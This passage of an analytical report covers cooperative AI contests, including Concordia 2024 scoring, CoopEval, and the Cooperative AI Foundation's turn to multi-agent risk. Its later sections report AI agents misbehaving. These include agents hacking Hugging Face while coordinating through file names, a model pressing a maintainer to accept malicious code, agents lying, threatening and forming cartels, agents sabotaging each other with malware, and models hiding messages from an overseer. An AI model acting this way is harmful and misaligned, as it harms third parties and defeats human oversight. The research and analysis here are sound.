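Maeve's argument was odd, though, because she was either offering to sell at a loss or lying about having paid two coins. Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise the exchange, and the summary described her as adaptable and patient, with "cooperative intent".

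The apple example also shows a weakness in the scoring. After the trouble with exploited bots in 2023, Trivedi and colleagues had recommended several measures of social welfare. Smith and colleagues instead tried to choose situations in which an agent does well if, and only if, it takes opportunities for mutual gain. In their general protocol, they proposed scoring an agent by the share of players who cooperate, but the contest scored agents by their individual returns. Once Maeve and Linnea are sure to make a deal, every extra fraction of a coin for one comes from the other. A score based on Maeve's own return therefore rewards her both for making the deal and for getting better terms at Linnea's expense.

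### The held-out scenarios and the final

During development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final versions on 14 held-out scenarios, with new times, places, numbers of players and bots. As in 2023, the entrants' agents were in the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. Some bots were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did. A few scenarios offered little chance of cooperation, to check that agents could protect themselves.

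Raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable, so the organisers ranked the entries by Elo, a system best known from chess. It turns results between pairs of competitors into a rating for each. On the usual scale, a competitor rated d points higher should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The five highest-rated entries went on to a final in which they played with each other. Smith and colleagues give the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. Their appendix shows results for the five entrants and a baseline agent, "rational_agent", which accounts for the difference.

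| Agent | Approach | First-round Elo (rank) | Final Elo (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| taehun_cgcal | Looks for common ground among the others while keeping its own expected profit in mind | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| fluffyagent_v16 | Infers the rules and the others' aims, then asks the model for advice based on game theory | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent_v3_plus2 | Rates the possible loss from each action from 0 to 10 and picks the lowest | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
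| super_agent | Considers the others' personalities and states of mind, and avoids risk | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| rational_agent | Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
| MegaMind | Chooses among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University, won with the first of these. Avinaash Anand K came second and Hyeonggeun Yun third. (Smith and colleagues remark that Cha's agent had never been in the top five before the final, but their own Elo table has it fourth.)

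MegaMind fell from first to last, below the baseline. But the first-round order was not very informative, because only 26 points separated the top five, and by the formula above, a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. Smith and colleagues also ranked the finalists by three voting methods, which treat each comparison between agents as a vote. The top three stayed in the same order under all three methods, so the winners' places look fairly secure. MegaMind moved up to fourth, and the baseline came last.

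### What the scores showed

The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest theoretically possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average agent scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Average scores came close to 0.9 in one scenario but were much lower in most.

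Two merchants who split the gains fairly would both score well below 1, because a merchant's highest possible return presumably comes from a price that leaves the other with almost nothing. The 0.426 score therefore does not measure how often agents cooperated. It is also not comparable with the 2023 scores, where 1 meant matching the best baseline.

The Cooperative AI Foundation announced that 15 submissions had done better than its highest baseline. This matches the Elo table, in which that baseline, rational_agent, ranks 16th. But when Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios, only five agents were significantly better than rational_agent. The other ten were ahead by margins that could be due to chance. Under alternative ranking methods, rational_agent places between 14th and 17th.

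Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios where agents had to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues then estimated each agent's abilities with the type of model that Tešić and colleagues used on the 2023 entries. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

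Persuasion may have appeared difficult partly because haggling over fruit was easy, since haggling was the only substrate the organisers did not label as involving persuasion. The ability model included a separate term for each substrate, which helps, but Smith and colleagues reported profiles only for agents whose scores the model could predict reasonably well. Persuasion can also serve deception as well as cooperation. The organisers' definition of the skill includes "maintaining cooperative intent", but this intent cannot be inferred from an agent's score.

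Recognising one's own side was very useful to some teams in 2023 but less successful in 2024. An entry called Sherlock tried to identify copies of itself and change its strategy when it found them. Secret AIgent also had a way to detect clones. Sherlock came 23rd in the Elo table and Secret AIgent 20th, both below the baseline. Either the clones were hard to spot in conversation, or the rest of each agent's design was weak.

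Smith and colleagues list several limits. Contestants reported much higher scores during development than they received in the final evaluation, which suggests that some had fitted their agents to the public scenarios. Gemma sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and the organisers lacked the resources to repeat the evaluation with other models. The 14 held-out scenarios were all in text and covered only a small part of social life.

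Judging by contestants' complaints in a survey that 20 teams answered, the most serious limit seems to have been the use of one small model. Contestants often found that an agent said one thing and then did another. Cha could tell his agent to look for common ground, but Gemma still had to find it, remember it and act on it. A low score could therefore come from an unwillingness to cooperate, a poor strategy or a model that had lost track of the conversation. Some teams also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which disrupted their comparisons.

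### Did the final encourage spite?

In July 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, in which Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that cooperation tournaments can reward players for hurting each other. He imagines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player can sometimes secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without losing any of its own. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one that wants to rank higher does, because the opponent may drop below it. Such a player might even give up a few of its own points to do so.

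His remedy is to divide the entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only against agents in the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own group, so it never plays against its competitors in the ranking. This provides less information, because with 40 entrants each agent would meet 20 opponents instead of 39.

The first round in 2024 already had roughly this form, because the entrants competed with each other for places but played with the organisers' bots. Hurting a bot did not affect a rival's rating. In the final, there were only six agents, and they played with the same agents they had to outrank. Oesterheld thinks spite matters more in small fields, where a given opponent is more likely to be a close rival.

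Suppose two finalists, A and B, are haggling, and the price on offer would give A 1 point and B 3 (again, invented numbers). If A refuses, both get nothing. A loses a point compared with the other four finalists but gains two compared with B. If B is the only agent A still has to beat to win the prize, refusing is the better choice.

The incentive therefore existed, but it is doubtful how much it affected the result. Teams wrote one agent for both rounds, and a spiteful habit could only have lost them points before the final. Cha described his winning agent as looking for common ground. But the makers of peace_agent wrote that they had tried to manipulate their opponents' reasoning in a "zero-sum competitive environment", which is not how the organisers saw the contest. The final ranking cannot show how much the incentive mattered, because an agent can rise either by doing well itself or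 by leaving its partners worse off. Oesterheld's remedy would have worked poorly with six finalists, since each would have met only three others. Testing the finalists separately with a new set of bots would have removed the incentive, but would have shown less about how well independently designed agents get along.

### Cooperation among newer models

Models have become far more capable since Gemma 2, but this has not made them reliably cooperative. Smith and colleagues could not tell unwilling agents from incompetent ones. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* addresses this problem by automating one side of the communication between agents, to show which side of a joint task was failing, and by using tasks in which agents lost nothing by helping. Explicit protocols doubled the performance of the less competent models. A tiny incentive to share improved the performance of models that were able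 to help but tended not to.

In September 2026 Emanuel Tewolde, who is also on the list of Concordia contestants, reported on CoopEval in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. CoopEval compared ways to make cooperation worthwhile. Six language models played each other in five games, most of them social dilemmas, and made more than 50,000 decisions. When they played only once, the recent models consistently defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Tewolde also cited a 2025 finding by Li and Shirado that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas.

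This is a different kind of failure from Maeve's muddled bargaining, since defecting is the best reply in a one-off dilemma. Tewolde and his co-workers therefore left the models alone and changed the rules around them. In their results, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| Rule | How it works | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The agents play once | 0.072 |
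| Reputation, with longer histories | Agents also see how a new partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on back | 0.227 |
| Reputation | Agents see a new partner's own recent record | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Agents may let a third party choose for them, depending on who else does so | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.801 |

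In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, the players could sign a contract that makes anyone who defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector would earn 2 points instead of 0, which is more than the 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating is therefore best whatever the other player does. An outsider's fine had the same effect, but under the contract the payment stays between the players.

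In theory, every rule in the table except "none" can support cooperation between rational players. The large differences come from how well the models used them. Tewolde suggests that a contract makes the new incentives obvious, whereas a reputation has to be interpreted, and the models did worse when they had more history to interpret. He warns that the rules could rank differently if other versions of them were used.

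The team also simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. Without any special rule, GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out and the average fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose above 0.99. These results are encouraging for anyone who can set the rules of a marketplace for agents, but they come from small games with known payoffs, and agents that cooperate well with each other may still collude against everyone else.

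Rivalry between teams can have a similar effect. Tonini and Galke (2025) put language models into teams for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Combining repeated play within teams with competition between teams substantially increased cooperation, even in one-off encounters. Competition may encourage agents to help their own team, but Oesterheld is concerned with individuals who don't belong to one.

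### Concordia after the contest

Google DeepMind released Concordia 2.0 on 4 July 2025. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, the game master is now an "entity" like the players, and separate engines run turn-based and simultaneous-move games. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) explain that users assemble both players and game masters from interchangeable parts. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, a researcher can replace only its planning component and see whether the agent improves. That would help researchers determine which part of an agent caused its failures, a question the contest left open. The contest ran on version 1.8.9, so repeating it exactly requires the old code.

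Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used the contest's Pub Coordination and Haggling games, but reduced each to a single choice from a fixed table of payoffs, with no talking. Their paper, *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*, tested a central planner that has to work out what each agent privately wants. The planner keeps a probability for each possible personality outside the language model and updates it by Bayes' rule, much as Wang and colleagues' cooks did in 2020. The planner came within 1% of the best possible result in the pub game and matched the best possible result in five of nine haggling set-ups. When Shi and colleagues tried the method in open-ended dialogue, the probabilities still changed as the agents spoke, but the scores did not improve.

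## The move towards multi-agent risk, 2023 to 2026

A multi-agent risk is a risk of harm from the interaction of several AI systems, even if each seems safe alone. In December 2023, just before the NeurIPS main conference, Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave a talk titled *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* at a separate workshop on AI alignment. He presented what he called "a big list of risks" (Hammond, 2023). He argued that systems of many advanced agents would soon appear in high-stakes settings, that they bring different kinds of risk from a single agent, and that too few researchers were working on them.

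Hammond was previewing a report that the foundation published 14 months later. In the same talk he advertised a negotiation contest for language models, which presumably became the Concordia Contest. The foundation was therefore planning its second contest while drafting its report on risk.

NeurIPS itself hosted a workshop on multi-agent security that month. The conference's page, *Multi-Agent Security*, lists six organisers: Christian Schroeder de Witt, Hawra Milani, Klaudia Krawiecka, Swapneel Mehta, Carla Cremer and Martin Strohmeier. None of them had organised the 2020 or 2021 workshops. On their own site, they called security the foundation of cooperation among AI agents, people, institutions and nations. They wanted to bring together researchers in computer security, AI safety and AI governance.

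The Cooperative AI Foundation had ties to the workshop but does not appear to have run it. According to an early grants page, the foundation had earlier promised $200,000 to support Schroeder de Witt's research in Jakob Foerster's laboratory at Oxford. Hammond co-wrote one contribution to the workshop, and Chandler Smith, later the lead author of the Concordia report, co-wrote another.

### The foundation's plans for 2024 and 2025

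In its strategy for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation warned that AI systems that are safe on their own may do harm together. It wanted to understand and "control" cooperation, and explained that it had avoided the word "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. Its mission was still to improve cooperative intelligence, and it hoped that AI would eventually help people with problems such as international conflict and climate change.

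In December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation replaced its deliberately broad call for grant proposals with a list of specific areas for 2025. It gave priority to evaluating the capabilities and tendencies of agents that matter for cooperation. According to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, the foundation had funded three proposals in 2024 for about £660,000, and two more worth about £170,000 were awaiting revision. That was less than half of what it had budgeted, and a large majority of applicants had proposed work outside its scope.

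This is weak evidence of a turn towards risk. The foundation narrowed the call mainly because applicants had misunderstood what it wanted. Such tests are also just as useful for building cooperative agents as for studying the harm those agents might do.

### The report of February 2025

The change is clearest in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote that they focused more than earlier cooperative AI agendas on how failures happen, and less on the capabilities needed to prevent them. They also covered unwanted cooperation and almost entirely left out the potential benefits of multi-agent systems. They meant the report to complement the earlier work.

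Many of the 44 authors had organised the NeurIPS events. Vincent Conitzer, Gillian Hadfield and Kate Larson came from the 2020 workshop, and Foerster and Edward Hughes from the 2021 one. Hammond, Jesse Clifton, Akbir Khan and Joel Leibo had helped to organise the Melting Pot Contest, and Smith the Concordia Contest. Schroeder de Witt was an author too. The report groups its authors by how much they contributed, and most of these contest organisers are in the top two groups, while the three from 2020 are advisers. (With so many authors, no one is assumed to endorse every claim.)

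Hammond and colleagues sort failures by two questions: whether we want the agents to cooperate, and how far the agents' goals agree.

**Miscoordination** occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. To illustrate it, the researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which they took to require moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they took to require moving left. A separate model described traffic scenes to both. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The high failure rate is unsurprising, since the researchers had trained the two models to move to opposite sides. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but cannot show how often real cars would fail this way.

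**Conflict** here means any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto-optimal, which is broader than its ordinary meaning and includes mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The example is GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Piatti and co-workers tested 15 models in 2024, and even with the most advanced ones, the shared resource survived in only 54% of runs. Newer models have the same problem. In Guo and colleagues' 2026 orchard game, every team ate the last apple.

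**Collusion** is cooperation we do not want, usually because it harms someone else. In 2017 many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices automatically. Profit margins rose by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with exactly two. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the programs learned to collude. Higher margins could also mean that the software was better at judging what drivers would pay, but the larger rise with only two stations fits collusion, which is easier with fewer rivals.

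*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that miscoordination will become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with what people want from the group.

They then list seven risk factors, which can contribute to more than one kind of failure:

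| Risk factor | How it can lead to harm |
| --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | A buyer who cannot check a used car refuses even a good one |
| Network effects | One agent's error spreads to many others |
| Selection pressures | Competition or training favours agents with harmful habits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to each other, like two Amazon pricing programs that ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
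| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or they use commitments to make threats |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use several agents to get around safeguards that would stop one |

Hammond's 2023 talk included an eighth factor, problems with training data, which the report covers partly under selection pressures. The report also draws on the NeurIPS series, including the 2021 workshop paper by Stastny and colleagues.

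### Incidents and money in 2026

When the report came out, the foundation's announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later Will Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, discussed three real incidents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*:

- During cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They left each other messages in the names of files, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so.
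- The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model had also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests.
- A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out.

Anderson's first lesson is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if its members are safe. The GTG-1002 case supports this best because each task looked innocent, although people had planned the attack. The OpenAI case is harder to interpret because OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse cyber tasks. The agents that found the messages were also probably already looking for ways to cheat.

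He also warns that when one agent misbehaves, many others may do so at the same time, and that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals, because an agent with a large goal needs more help. The evidence for the second warning is mixed, since the OpenAI agents were only trying to get the answers to their test.

On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a research fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research funding agency ARIA, and support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Its announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, describes grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million, with awards due in autumn 2026. The fund is more than ten times what the foundation awarded through its 2024 grant call.

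Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that it had spent a decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, and that most safety evaluations still test models in isolation. The partners asked for realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, stronger systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control agents after deployment.

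The full call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, rules out work on general cooperative capabilities without a clear safety motivation. It also rules out methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers test them only on single agents or pairs, AI that mainly helps people cooperate with one another, and simple games with no credible link to realistic populations of agents.

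Much of what the NeurIPS workshops accepted would not qualify for funding under the call. The kitchen experiments of Wang and colleagues would be excluded as work on capabilities. The concert game of Stastny and colleagues would be excluded as a toy system, although the funders do want to study the problem it addresses, which is separately built agents that fail together. Schmidt Sciences says that it excluded some topics because people are pursuing them through other channels. The call also welcomes tools for promoting cooperation among frontier models in complex settings, so the exclusions do not prove that the foundation has given up on everything they cover.

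### NeurIPS in 2025 and 2026

The NeurIPS series stopped, so it did not make the same move towards multi-agent risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog lists no post up to September 2026 announcing another workshop or contest at NeurIPS.

The closest successor in 2025 was the MindGames Challenge, run by other researchers, including Yoram Bachrach, one of the 2020 organisers. In the NeurIPS programme, they said they wanted to test and advance the "cooperative intelligence of LLM agents" through games that involved coordinating and spotting hidden opponents. *MindGames* (2026), a paper by the organisers and participants, presents the challenge more generally as a test of social and strategic reasoning.

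NeurIPS selected 16 competitions for its 2026 conference, none of them about cooperation (NeurIPS, 2026). The workshops take place from 11 to 13 December in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. NeurIPS's preliminary list has 102 workshops, chosen from 454 valid proposals. None has cooperative AI in its title; the closest titles are "The Agentic Web", "AI for Peace" and "Agents in the Wild". A Sydney workshop on interpreting agents' behaviour has its own contest, in which agents bargain, negotiate and persuade. ACL's *GLEE Competition* notice lists a $6,000 prize pool.

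Work on cooperation therefore continues at NeurIPS under other names. It is unclear whether the foundation applied to return. With more than three-quarters of workshop proposals rejected, the foundation's absence is weak evidence of its priorities. It has appeared at other conferences, including ICLR 2026, where it co-hosted a social event on how to encourage cooperation among agents and prevent collusion.

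### What stayed the same

The foundation did shift its focus from building cooperative agents towards risk, but interest in risk predated the shift, and work on cooperative agents continued after it began. The organisers of the 2020 workshop had already asked for work on exclusion, collusion and coercion. In their calls for entries, the organisers of both contests still asked for agents that cooperate well, even though Hammond was drafting his list of risks by the time of the first contest. In their December 2025 report, Smith and colleagues still present the Concordia Contest as a way to measure cooperative intelligence.

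The foundation also still works on helping people cooperate. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, became a trustee in May 2025, and Thore Graepel, another 2020 organiser, did so in October. The foundation's recent posts cover AI for democracy and AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, as well as safety incidents and governance.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's summer schools also cover both the opportunities and the risks of interacting AI systems, which is how the managing director described the field in the foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*. That year, Tang spoke on democratic deliberation and Schroeder de Witt on security. According to the foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, Hammond recommended research on multi-agent evaluations and collusion, and Nisarg Shah discussed how language models can write proposals that bridge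 opposing groups. The best project prize went to a proposal on improving the outcomes of bargaining games, a topic that would have fitted the 2021 workshop.

The foundation seems to have added a large programme on risk to its older work. The balance between the two has shifted most in its funding, which depends on its partners' aims as well as its own.

### Could better cooperation make collusion easier?

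One objection to cooperative AI is that it could teach machines to work together against people. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, and suppose that the players are two petrol stations. "Cooperating" now means keeping prices high, and "defecting" means undercutting the other station:

| Outcome | Stations | Customers (invented) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep prices high | 3, 3 | 0 | 6 |
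| Both undercut | 1, 1 | 6 | **8** |

The game is the same as before, except that someone outside it now pays for the stations' cooperation. A pricing agent that has learned mutual cooperation from the stations' payoffs alone has also learned to fix prices.

Collusion could also weaken attempts to make AI safe. Some developers use one model to check another's work, which fails if the two cooperate to hide a problem. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which models that had not been trained for the task tried to pass hidden messages past an equally capable overseer. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do so.

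The incidents of 2026 make the objection more serious. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction was an important reason they deferred to each other during the attack on Hugging Face. If so, training agents to cooperate on useful tasks also helped them cooperate in the attack.

Defenders of the field can point to the foundation's definition of cooperative intelligence, which excludes price-fixing if social welfare includes the welfare of customers. This answers the charge that the field aims at collusion, but people could still use the same skills to collude. For this reason, the foundation speaks of controlling cooperation, and the Melting Pot organisers aimed for differential progress.

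A better reply is that collusion does not depend on research into cooperation. The German pricing programs apparently learned to collude by pursuing profit. Anderson gives a more recent case from Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents with conflicting instructions for the same code sabotaged each other with malware. Making agents less cooperative therefore has its own dangers and does not prevent cartels.

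I find this reply convincing as a defence of research on rules, on detecting collusion, and on when agents should refuse to cooperate, but less convincing for work that simply makes agents better at coordinating. According to Hammond and colleagues, miscoordination is the failure that general progress is most likely to reduce anyway, so such work is less needed and may still make collusion easier.

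Even the more defensible research needs a way to tell the two kinds of cooperation apart. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, cites work by Idowu and others that lists this "boundary problem" among the open challenges. The boundary is easy to find in the petrol example because the table includes the customers' losses. A monitor with access only to two agents' messages and prices would have to work out who else is affected and by how much.
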